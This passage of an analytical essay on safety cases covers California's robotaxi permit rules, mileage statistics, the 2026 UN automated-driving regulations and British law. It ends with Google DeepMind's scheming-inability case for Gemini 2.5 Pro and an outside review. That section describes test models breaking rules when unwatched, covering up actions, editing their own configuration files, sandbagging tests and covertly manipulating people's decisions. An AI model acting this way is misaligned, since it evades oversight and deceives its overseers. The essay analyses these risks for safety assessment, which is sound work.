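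Carmakers objected to the safety case requirement as soon as they saw a draft. In October 2024 their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), complained that the DMV had not fully defined what a safety case must contain and that some of the contents would be confidential. It also doubted that the DMV could do the work without more expert staff. The DMV made its formal proposal in April 2025, received 80 written comments and revised the text twice.

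In its second revision, the California DMV deleted the words "completed" and "compliance with" from the safety case requirement (*Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*, 2026). The DMV reasoned that a safety case is never complete because operators refine it for as long as the system exists. It also recognised that no single standard covers all of automated driving, so it does not prescribe one, and operators must state which standards and methods they used. This goal-setting approach suits a technology that is still changing, but it makes applicants harder to compare.

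The DMV also decided that operators should describe how their evidence supports the safety case rather than submit all of it, because the evidence could be "highly technical and voluminous". Britain's nuclear regulator does not read everything either, but it chooses what to read from the full safety case, whereas the DMV starts with the applicant's summary. A summary of the Nimrod's safety case would have mentioned a fire suppression system without revealing that the system did not exist. The DMV can ask for more information, so the quality of its review will depend on whether it knows what to ask for.

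The DMV responded to doubts about its expertise by giving itself the option of consulting outside experts, which state law already encouraged. It said that contracts would require these experts to keep information confidential and that exemptions in California's public records law would protect trade secrets. These answers may satisfy the companies, but they may also leave outsiders little chance to check the DMV's judgement.

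The new rules also leave open who the experts will be. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected in its comments on the revised draft that the DMV had not published criteria for choosing them. The DMV may also lack the money to pay them. An operator pays $3,275 to have a deployment application processed, which would cover only a few days of a specialist's time. The DMV nevertheless determined that the new rules would impose no cost on any state agency, and said it had relied on no studies or data in doing so. British nuclear operators, by contrast, pay for the regulator's work on their safety cases.

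### Deciding which risks are unreasonable

The DMV must approve a deployment application if the operator has supplied everything required and has done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The DMV can refuse the application if it finds such a risk. An operator that disagrees can ask for a hearing before the DMV's director or a member of its staff.

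The rules do not define "unreasonable risk." The DMV took the phrase from the standard that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, uses to investigate vehicle defects. Those investigations usually start with a fault in a particular component, so the phrase is harder to apply to a system that does all the driving. "Unreasonable" could mean more dangerous than the average motorist, more dangerous than a sober and attentive one, or more dangerous than the operator could reasonably have made it. The last reading would resemble the British ALARP test. A car could pass under one reading and fail under another, and California has not said which it will use.

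An earlier California DMV *Final Statement of Reasons* records a complaint from the AAA motoring clubs that it was unclear what data or criteria the DMV used to approve testing or deployment under the older rules. In the latest consultation, some members of the public wanted a fixed rule requiring a public hearing for any company with more than three accidents. The DMV declined because it preferred to judge the system as a whole. It also declined to give vehicles its own driving test, like the one teenagers take with a DMV examiner, before issuing a permit.

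By June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received permits for driverless testing. The California Assembly Transportation Committee described Waymo, a sister company of Google, as the only company with a deployment permit, but elsewhere put the number at "one or two". Its briefing, written about six weeks after the new rules, does not mention any permit being granted or refused under them.

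### Changes and restrictions

An operator needs the DMV's approval before it deploys vehicles on new types of road or in new areas, changes their operating hours, adds a new model or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. It also needs approval to change the level of automation or remove a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog. It must describe an updated safety case in each application.

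This list does not include replacing the driving software. The DMV had proposed that operators submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to the core safety information. It dropped the proposal after operators objected that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome. The DMV now receives a description of the safety case when an operator submits an application or when the DMV requests one.

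The arrangement is weakest in how it handles software changes after a permit is granted. A nuclear operator modifies its plant occasionally and must classify each change by its effect on safety, whereas a robotaxi company can send new software to its whole fleet at once. If the streets and hours stay the same, the cars that the DMV approved could soon be running quite different software. A company that already has a deployment permit may not have to describe a safety case until it wants to expand or the DMV requests one.

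The DMV's new, stronger enforcement powers let it reduce an operator's fleet, limit its area or hours, stop it from driving in certain weather, or require a safety driver. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. They are much like the limits Cruise accepted voluntarily in August 2023. A regulator is more likely to use a power that does not put a company out of business, so operators have more reason to take it seriously. Before 2026, the DMV had acted against only two operators.

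### What 50,000 miles can show

The minimum mileage looks like the most objective part of the permit, but it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a vehicle has serious events, such as crashes that injure someone, at an average rate of *r* per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−rn). Statisticians usually work with 95% confidence, which means ruling out any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate that they cannot rule out is therefore:

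e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After 50,000 miles without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is 3/50,000, or about one event every 16,700 miles. A typical American driver covers that distance in about 15 months. For a heavy truck that has driven 500,000 miles without an event, the limit is about one every 167,000 miles.

Human drivers do far better than this. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6.1 million police-reported crashes. About 1.7 million of those crashes injure someone, and around 40,000 people die on the road each year.

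| Event | Human average | Clean miles needed to rule out a worse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash recorded by police | One in 520,000 miles | 1.6 million |
| Crash with an injury | One in 1.9 million miles | 5.6 million |
| Death | One in 80 million miles | 240 million |

The 50,000-mile minimum for a light vehicle is less than 1% of the distance needed to assess its injury rate and about one five-thousandth of the distance needed to assess its death rate. A system ten times as likely as a human driver to cause an injury would have a 77% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without injuring anyone.

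A longer test can fail a safe system. A system twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need about 380 million miles in total to rule out a rate worse than the human average. An operator cannot drive that far before it receives permission to operate.

The California DMV based the minimum mileage for light vehicles on the mileage of companies whose applications it had already approved, rather than on a level of risk. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, argued that mileage is not a reliable sign of safety and that the safety case should provide the evidence. The DMV kept the minimums but said it would not rely on them alone.

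Another limitation of miles with a safety driver is that they test the car and the human together, so the driver may prevent the crashes that the test is supposed to reveal. California used to require companies to report every disengagement, when the system switched off or the driver took over, but the new rules cover only takeovers in response to a system failure. Companies had argued, correctly, that many disengagements were routine. But a driver who takes over as a precaution cannot know what the car would have done, and the company no longer has to report the event.

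The DMV can learn more from events that happen often, such as hard braking. Operators must report hard braking during testing if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second. If this happened once every 1,000 miles, a 50,000-mile test would produce about 50 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%. The operator would still have to show that less hard braking means fewer crashes, since a car that never brakes hard may be failing to detect hazards. The reporting requirement covers only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets.

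### Waymo's mileage

Waymo has much more evidence than a new applicant. It drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. By the end of that period, it was carrying more than a million passengers a month.

Even 61.5 million miles is too short a distance to estimate a death rate precisely. At the national rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.77 deaths over that distance and would have a 46% chance of causing none. If Waymo had caused none, its death rate could still be about four times the human average under the 3/n rule. Waymo's miles in other states narrow the range of plausible rates.

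Injury crashes provide a better test, because human drivers would have had about 33 of them over the same distance at the national rate. A large difference from 33 would be hard to attribute to chance. But the national rate includes motorways and country roads, so a fair comparison would use the injury crash rate of human drivers on similar streets.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's driverless cars in four cities with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The first figure is based on only a few crashes, and the researchers work for Waymo. Even so, the study provides direct evidence about safety, which few of the safety cases in nuclear power or offshore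 oil could offer.

The national figures are harder to interpret because they cover many companies and do not show who was at fault. Companies have reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths to NHTSA since 2021, and only seven of the injury crashes were serious. With two deaths on record, the industry would need to have driven about 500 million miles to show with 95% confidence that deaths in crashes involving its vehicles were rarer per mile than the average for human drivers.

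Waymo's record also cannot show that another company's cars are safe, and it applies to Waymo's own future cars only if new software is at least as safe as the old. Waymo could support that assumption by replaying past journeys and crashes with the new software before releasing it. The safety case would then include the argument that miles driven with the old software are still evidence of safety, and the DMV would have to judge that argument.

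### What the rest of the case must carry

A new operator with 50,000 miles of driving has to get almost all its evidence about serious crashes from other sources, such as simulation, closed-track tests and analysis of how equipment might fail. California requires tests in controlled conditions before a vehicle goes on public roads, and it accepts simulation data in support of an updated safety case.

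Simulation can cover dangerous situations that a car would rarely meet on the road. An operator might simulate a child running out from behind a parked van 10,000 times, varying the child's speed, the light and how wet the road is. Even if the simulated car stops every time, a real car might not, so the operator also has to run some of the same tests on a track, with a real car and a dummy, and show that the simulator predicted the results. Someone also has to ask which situations the simulator leaves out, and the rules' optional wording on unknown dangers could do the most harm here.

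Failure analysis has to find combinations of events that neither simulation nor ordinary driving is likely to produce. In October 2021, a test car from Pony.ai, another developer, hit a road divider and a street sign in California. Because of a tiny rounding discrepancy, a diagnostic check wrongly reported that the car's location data did not match. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit. A clean driving record up to that day would have provided almost no evidence about this fault, but an engineer who asked what would happen if the check were wrong could have found it.

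The safety case must also deal with failures that affect many cars at once. The 3/n rule treats events as independent, which is reasonable for most collisions but not for a fleet that runs the same software. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles safely, but that record had not shown how the cars and their support staff would perform when so many cars needed help at once.

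Since 1 July 2026, applicants for permits to run light driverless vehicles have had to certify that trained staff will answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. An operator can easily meet that standard on an ordinary night, but to show that it would do so in a blackout, it would need to estimate how many cars might stop at once and how long each call would take, and then test its staff at that load.

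## Approval of automated driving under the 2026 UN rules and British law

A Californian permit does not allow a robotaxi company to operate in Germany or Japan. On 24 June 2026, governments adopted common rules for self-driving vehicles at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards. The rules took roughly ten years to finalise, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and they make the safety case the main way for manufacturers to show that a vehicle is fit for the road.

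### One set of requirements, two legal systems

The Forum adopted two instruments with almost the same technical content because its members work under two treaties. According to Inside Global Tech, countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 treaty must follow it and recognise one another's approvals. A regulation under the 1998 treaty is a template that each country can turn into national law.

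| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 | 1998 |
| Main users | EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain | United States, China, Canada |
| Who decides before sale | A national approval authority | Depends on national law; in the United States, the manufacturer |
| Position in December 2026 | Not yet in force | Adopted, but with no effect until a country acts on it |

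The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the rules to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer needs "type approval" from an authority that examines the vehicle design and can refuse it. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, investigates defects once the vehicles are in use. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country that signed the 1998 treaty is expected to start bringing a new regulation into its own law or explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA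 has so far announced only an update to its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that, without independent assessment, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supported the global regulation but opposed any review before sale, saying NHTSA had no legal authority to conduct one. It suggested that NHTSA check documents and audit companies instead. NHTSA would then receive safety cases without deciding whether to accept them before sale, and a mistake might not be found by anyone outside the company until a crash was investigated.

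### Why there are few pass marks

Traditional vehicle rules specify a test and a required result, such as the distance in which a car must stop from a given speed. In March, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the Forum that the new rules rely less on such tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the record of that meeting.

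Driving involves too many situations to cover with a fixed list of tests. Suppose ten features of a scene matter, such as the light, the road surface and the speed of a cyclist, and each can take five values. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If each test took ten minutes, a test track working day and night would need 186 years to run them all. A shorter published list would be practical, but manufacturers could tune their software to pass it.

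The manufacturer must instead combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and argue that together they cover the situations the vehicle could reasonably be expected to meet. In the January 2026 draft, the safety case describes the system, explains the safety concept and sets out claims, arguments and evidence. The draft also requires an independent review, but the Alliance complained that it was unclear whether the reviewer could be one of the manufacturer's employees. The approval authority may run its own tests to confirm the results.

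Some of the draft's requirements are more definite. The system's driving must not cause collisions, and after a collision the vehicle must remain stationary unless a "road safety agent" directs otherwise. Cruise's car would have broken such a rule in San Francisco in 2023, when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The Alliance objected that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A car waiting in a fast lane could cause a second crash, so the manufacturer would still have to analyse where its vehicles are likely to stop.

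### Whether to believe a simulator

Simulation supplies much of the evidence about rare dangers, so the rules set credibility criteria for the simulator. The manufacturer has to show how closely the simulator's results match reality and where they stop being reliable.

Suppose a simulated car on a wet road stops 1.5 metres short of a child. If real cars on a wet track take up to 2 metres longer to stop than the simulator predicts, the run does not support the claim that the car would avoid the child. An assessor who saw only the list of simulated successes would count the run as a pass.

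The draft criteria also cover the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance called this too prescriptive and wanted authorities to judge the simulator by its output. That approach works when engineers can compare the output with a measurement, as they can for braking on a wet track. They can't stage a motorway pile-up to check a simulated one, so the assessor has to ask how the model was built and whether the people who built it were competent.

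### The competent and careful driver

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The phrase rules out comparison with drunk or distracted drivers, who lower the average safety of human drivers. But it does not define how quickly this driver reacts or how far ahead the driver looks, and whether a crash counts as a failure can depend on these assumptions.

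In this example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

- Driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds: 10.4 m before braking + 13.8 m of braking = 24.2 m, so the car stops in time
- Driver who reacts in 1 second: 13.9 m + 13.8 m = 27.7 m, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h

A manufacturer that chose the slower driver as its benchmark could class the collision as unavoidable. The Alliance and Consumer Reports usually want different things from a regulator, but both asked for objective criteria. The Alliance also quoted NHTSA's view that the data and methods needed for performance standards "do not yet exist".

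The drafting group replied in a proposed passage of its guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The group calls the human driver a "general concept" and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may model a reference driver, as in the calculation above, or compare the system's behaviour with good driving. The group does not presume that any method is better than another, and it warns that data about human drivers need careful selection.

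This at least shows the choice to an assessor, who can challenge a one-second reaction time. It still lets the applicant propose its own pass mark, and two authorities could accept different ones. A fixed reaction time would be easier to enforce but would barely test the skills that prevent most emergencies, such as slowing down beside a row of parked vans.

### What an audit can reveal

The rules also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system. Much of a safety case consists of promises about what the company will do, and a reader cannot tell from the document whether staff keep them.

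For example, a safety case might include the claim that engineers investigate every unexpected hard stop. An auditor can ask for last month's list, pick 30 stops at random and check the company's records for who looked at each one and whether anything changed. If the company had ignored 10% of its hard stops, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If it had ignored only 1%, the chance would be 26%. An audit is therefore likely to expose a habit of ignoring stops but will probably miss a single lapse. Interviews can show whether staff know about the safety case at all. A few conversations at RAF Kinloss would have shown that hardly anyone who maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed.

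Audits matter even more for vehicles whose software changes often, because an authority could not reassess the whole safety case for every release. It can instead check how the manufacturer decides whether a change is safe, who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has. California's permit rules have no equivalent check on new software. The drafting group still has to settle some details. Its list of later work, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds".

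Under proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, auditors verify that the company's safety policy covers matters such as governance, evidence of commitment to safety and ways of involving staff in a safety culture. One proposal weakens the guidance on communication. The earlier wording expected "effective communication channels", but the new wording refers only to their existence. The proposal also replaces an expectation that the company will actively develop its staff's competence with one that it will have and maintain training plans. Auditors can quickly check that a training plan exists, but this won't identify a company that practises "paper safety", because such a company will certainly have one.

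The Alliance also argued, correctly, that auditing a company's processes does not set a minimum level of safety for the vehicle. The manufacturer therefore also needs a convincing safety case.

### Correcting a case after approval

A manufacturer that tests thoroughly and writes an honest safety case can still be wrong about how its vehicles will behave in traffic, so the rules require it to monitor vehicles in service and report to the authority. According to Consumer Reports, the January draft sets three levels of urgency for reporting: timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends.

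Serious collisions count as critical occurrences. The draft used medical attention and the need for a tow truck as thresholds. The Alliance thought these too low, because someone might need only a bandage, or a car might need towing after a minor knock disabled a sensor. Manufacturers must also report certain failures that hurt nobody, including breaking the driving requirements and failing to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop, when the system can no longer drive safely.

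The reports are most useful when they can contradict a number in the safety case. Suppose a manufacturer's 2,000 cars drive a total of 80 million miles a year, and the manufacturer claimed they would fail to notice a stationary vehicle once every 10 million miles.

- Expected in three months: 20 million ÷ 10 million = 2 failures
- Reported: 8 failures
- Chance of 8 or more if the claim were true: about 1 in 900

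The authority could conclude within three months that the claim was almost certainly wrong. A test fleet of 50 cars with the same annual mileage per car would have needed ten years to cover 20 million miles. But the authority needs to know how far the cars have driven to do this calculation, which is why Consumer Reports urged NHTSA to require mileage reporting. The manufacturer must also identify the failures, and a car that fails to detect a stationary vehicle but passes it by luck may record nothing unusual.

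Manufacturers could spot safety problems earlier by tracking near misses. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that this measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The recordings are of human drivers, so a manufacturer would have to show that short following distances also predict crashes by its own software.

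SAE, an engineering standards body, points out in a proposal that the rules do not require a report when a vehicle completes its controlled stop in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This gap could matter a great deal in cities. Waymo's cars stopped in large numbers when San Francisco's traffic signals failed in 2025. On SAE's reading, a car that blocked a junction this way would have reached its mitigated risk condition, and the stop alone would not trigger a report. The European Commission has since proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

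Under the 1958 treaty, a country that finds approved vehicles in breach of a regulation must tell the authority that approved them. That authority must ensure that the manufacturer corrects the problem, and it can withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban the vehicles until the problem is corrected. Because the standard broadly prohibits unreasonable risk, a fault that nobody thought to test for can still breach it, even if the car might have remained compliant under a fixed list of tests.

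Correction also requires somebody to find the cause. Japan has warned the drafting group about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. These systems can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps, but engineers may be unable to reproduce or explain a mistake. After a crash, the manufacturer could retrain the model and show that it now handles the scene that caused the crash, but would have more trouble showing that the same weakness did not remain in other scenes or that retraining had introduced no new one. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering changes to the rules.

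### Uneven skill among authorities

The Alliance told NHTSA that no country had the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft required. The Alliance had an interest in saying so because it opposed review before sale, but the concern is plausible, since HSE struggled to assess offshore safety cases on time. The draft also left unclear what qualifications auditors would need and how often audits would take place.

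Because countries that apply the regulation are expected to recognise each other's approvals, a shallow review by one authority affects them all. Manufacturers also have a reason to apply wherever the review is easiest. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval, and Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting it. Small countries can therefore accept approvals without building a team of specialists, but they depend on the granting country's specialists.

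The Forum's members have responded by issuing shared guidance in November 2026 and holding workshops where authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules. The first workshop took place on 15 October. The European Commission has proposed harmonising the audit provisions, and the drafting group plans to review mutual recognition. These measures should help authorities ask similar questions, but they do not give weaker authorities the engineers they need to judge the answers. No outside body is responsible for rechecking a sample of approvals.

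### Britain's separate permissions

Britain helped draft the UN rules, but its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds its own permissions. Under the Act, the company responsible for the vehicle and the company that runs the service have separate duties, although one business can hold both roles.

The first permission is authorisation of the vehicle. The government must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. Type approval from another country does not replace authorisation.

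The second permission is an operator's licence, for journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. A carmaker could obtain authorisation for a robotaxi and sell the vehicle to a taxi firm, which would need the licence. The firm would be responsible for matters such as maintenance and the staff who help vehicles remotely.

The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and it can fine a company or order it to correct a problem. Withholding safety information, or giving false safety information, can be a criminal offence. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn their causes without assigning blame. Cruise's incomplete account of its collision in San Francisco shows why a regulator might want both criminal penalties for withholding information and its own investigators.

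The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations. In July 2026, Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, wrote that the government still had to develop the secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use. He expected the UN rules to shape the technical requirements and advised manufacturers to prepare robust safety cases. In June 2025, the government had said it aimed to bring the full regime into effect in the second half of 2027.

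Separate permissions make it clearer whom to punish, but the safety arguments must be consistent with each other. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at a flooded road and requests help, and nobody answers for ten minutes. The carmaker may have assumed in its safety case that someone would reply within 30 seconds, while the taxi firm assumed in its staffing plan that a stopped car is safe. An assessor who reads only one of these documents may find its assumption reasonable. Britain raised a related problem with the UN drafting group in October 2026, suggesting possible new requirements for how a vehicle performs if expected remote support does not arrive.

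## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in May 2025. No licence depended on it, whereas a carmaker that wants type approval has to convince an authority that its safety case is good enough. Google DeepMind made enough of its reasoning public for outsiders to examine it, and six of them published a review in April 2026.

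The safety case, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, deals with "scheming", in which an AI model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It is very hard to prove that a model has no such aims, so Phuong and colleagues argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm, even if it had such aims. This is called an inability argument.

### The argument

The review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), sets out the argument in two steps:

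1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and "top human-level" means as good as the most skilled people. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, such as which files control what it may do. The conclusion follows if both steps are true, so any doubt must be about the steps.

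The first step compares the model with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which reuses the argument for a later model, lists sabotage of code, research and decisions as three routes to severe harm.

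### The tests

The second step rests on 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, Google DeepMind has the model work as a customer support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model scores best if it works out when it can break the rules without being caught. In another, the model has to cover up what it has done. In a typical awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing its own configuration file.

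Google DeepMind compared the model's stealth scores with those of people who attempted the same tasks, and it set a minimum success rate for awareness.

| | Stealth tests passed | Awareness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as people on two stealth tests, with success rates of about 44% and 35%. It failed all 50 attempts at each of eight of the 11 awareness tests, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%.

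Fifty failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 6%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to crash-free miles. A model that succeeded 2% of the time would have a 36% chance of failing all 50 attempts, but would succeed about 200 times in 10,000 similar tasks in deployment. A low success rate is more reassuring when the task requires stealth, because a model that gets caught may not have another chance.

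### Six reviewers, one day a week

The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the AI safety organisation SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a combined total of roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which reviewer Robin Bloomfield had helped devise.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended meaning of the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. They thanked the company for publishing the case and praised its clear structure, thoughtful tests and openness about some of its weaknesses.

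To counter confirmation bias, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. This first reading already revealed many of the problems they later described in detail, although some reviewers had never worked on a safety case. They say that with closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. A regulator might save much of the four person-months of review in the same way.

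### What harm, and from what system?

The safety case's main claim is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The reviewers found important parts of this claim undefined.

| Question | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| How bad is "severe"? | The case gives no threshold; another Google DeepMind paper leaves the question to society |
| What is the "AI model"? | It could be the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards |
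| Where will people use it? | The case refers to "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| How long does the case last? | It covers "immediate successors" within four months, but sets no measurable limits |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, and they chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also divided the deployed system into 11 components, including the people who assign and approve work, the language model's memory, its tools and the software that monitors it. In their view, the tests examined only one component, the language model. This is slightly unfair, because Google DeepMind tested the model as an agent that could use tools and edit files. But the tests did not reproduce the permissions, accumulated memory and human supervision of a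 real workplace.

These gaps affect the result as well as the wording. During a short test, a model might fail to discover how its workplace is monitored, then later find the answer at work in a document from a colleague. It would then have information that the safety case assumed it could not get, even though it had not become more capable.

The case also lacked a criticality analysis, which determines how strong the evidence needs to be. Carmakers, for example, assess how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether a driver could still control the car, then apply stricter methods to brakes than to a radio. The reviewers rated the Gemini case as highly critical because the harm could be severe, the model might have access to systems used by billions of people, and overseers might not notice covert sabotage in time to stop it.

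### Severe harm without stealth

The first step had the weakest support. A diagram in the safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They also thought the works cited for the awareness requirement showed that awareness is relevant to safety, but not that harm requires it.

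The reviewers then looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to powerful systems made a mistake that ordinary checks failed to stop, without anyone having to hide anything.

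Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example by their definition. Google DeepMind could also object that both incidents were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could make the same kind of change that CrowdStrike made by accident. If people checking a change can miss a dangerous error that nobody tried to conceal, they could also miss one that a model disguised with only moderate skill. The example therefore casts doubt on the claim that sabotage needs the stealth of the most skilled people, though it does not show that sabotage needs no stealth.

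Google DeepMind had already noted that a model might need less stealth than an employee because it might work too fast for people to follow, write more code than they can check or use techniques they don't understand. Ten of the 20 defeaters the reviewers list came from Google DeepMind's own paper. The company said these doubts were important but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. As with the open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case, the doubts were written down but not resolved.

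### How doubt adds up

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor has 20% doubt about the first step and 5% doubt about the second. The argument needs both steps, so it fails if either is false:

- Doubt about the whole argument: up to 20% + 5% = 25%
- If the doubts are independent: 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%
- If better tests remove all doubt about the second step: 20%

The 25% is the highest possible chance that the argument fails, not the chance of a disaster. For a disaster to happen, the model would also need harmful aims and an opportunity to act on them, and other safeguards might still stop it.

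Better tests of the model cannot reduce the 20%, because they measure its abilities, and the first step is about what causing harm requires. Similarly, a bank might argue that a clerk cannot steal because theft requires a forged signature and the clerk has poor handwriting. If the clerk can transfer money without a signature, more handwriting tests will not make the bank safer.

Google DeepMind would need evidence about its oversight to strengthen the first step. The reviewers suggest measuring how well people and monitoring software perform under realistic attack. For example, the company could plant 100 harmful changes among ordinary code and count how many go undetected. If 15 crude ones did, the claim that a saboteur needs exceptional stealth would be hard to defend.

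The second step is easier to satisfy because the model needs to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests missed dangerous stealth and a 25% chance that they missed dangerous awareness. If these errors are independent, the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. But a model could cause both errors by recognising the tests and deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The doubt about the second step could then be as high as 20%, and the doubt about the whole argument as high as 40%.

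Larger safety cases need even more certainty about each part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) analysed a small part of an argument that an AI model could not make cyberattacks worse. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level for a question such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

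This arithmetic perversely gives a developer a lower score for stating another necessary assumption than for leaving it out. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether a model is safe. In the invented example, it implies that Google DeepMind should spend its next month on oversight instead of a twelfth awareness test.

### What a failed test can show

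The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if Google DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It failed the awareness tests | Moderate |
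| It lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The outside review found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim. Two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those, the decision sabotage test, various models changed people's decisions without detection in 35–56% of attempts.

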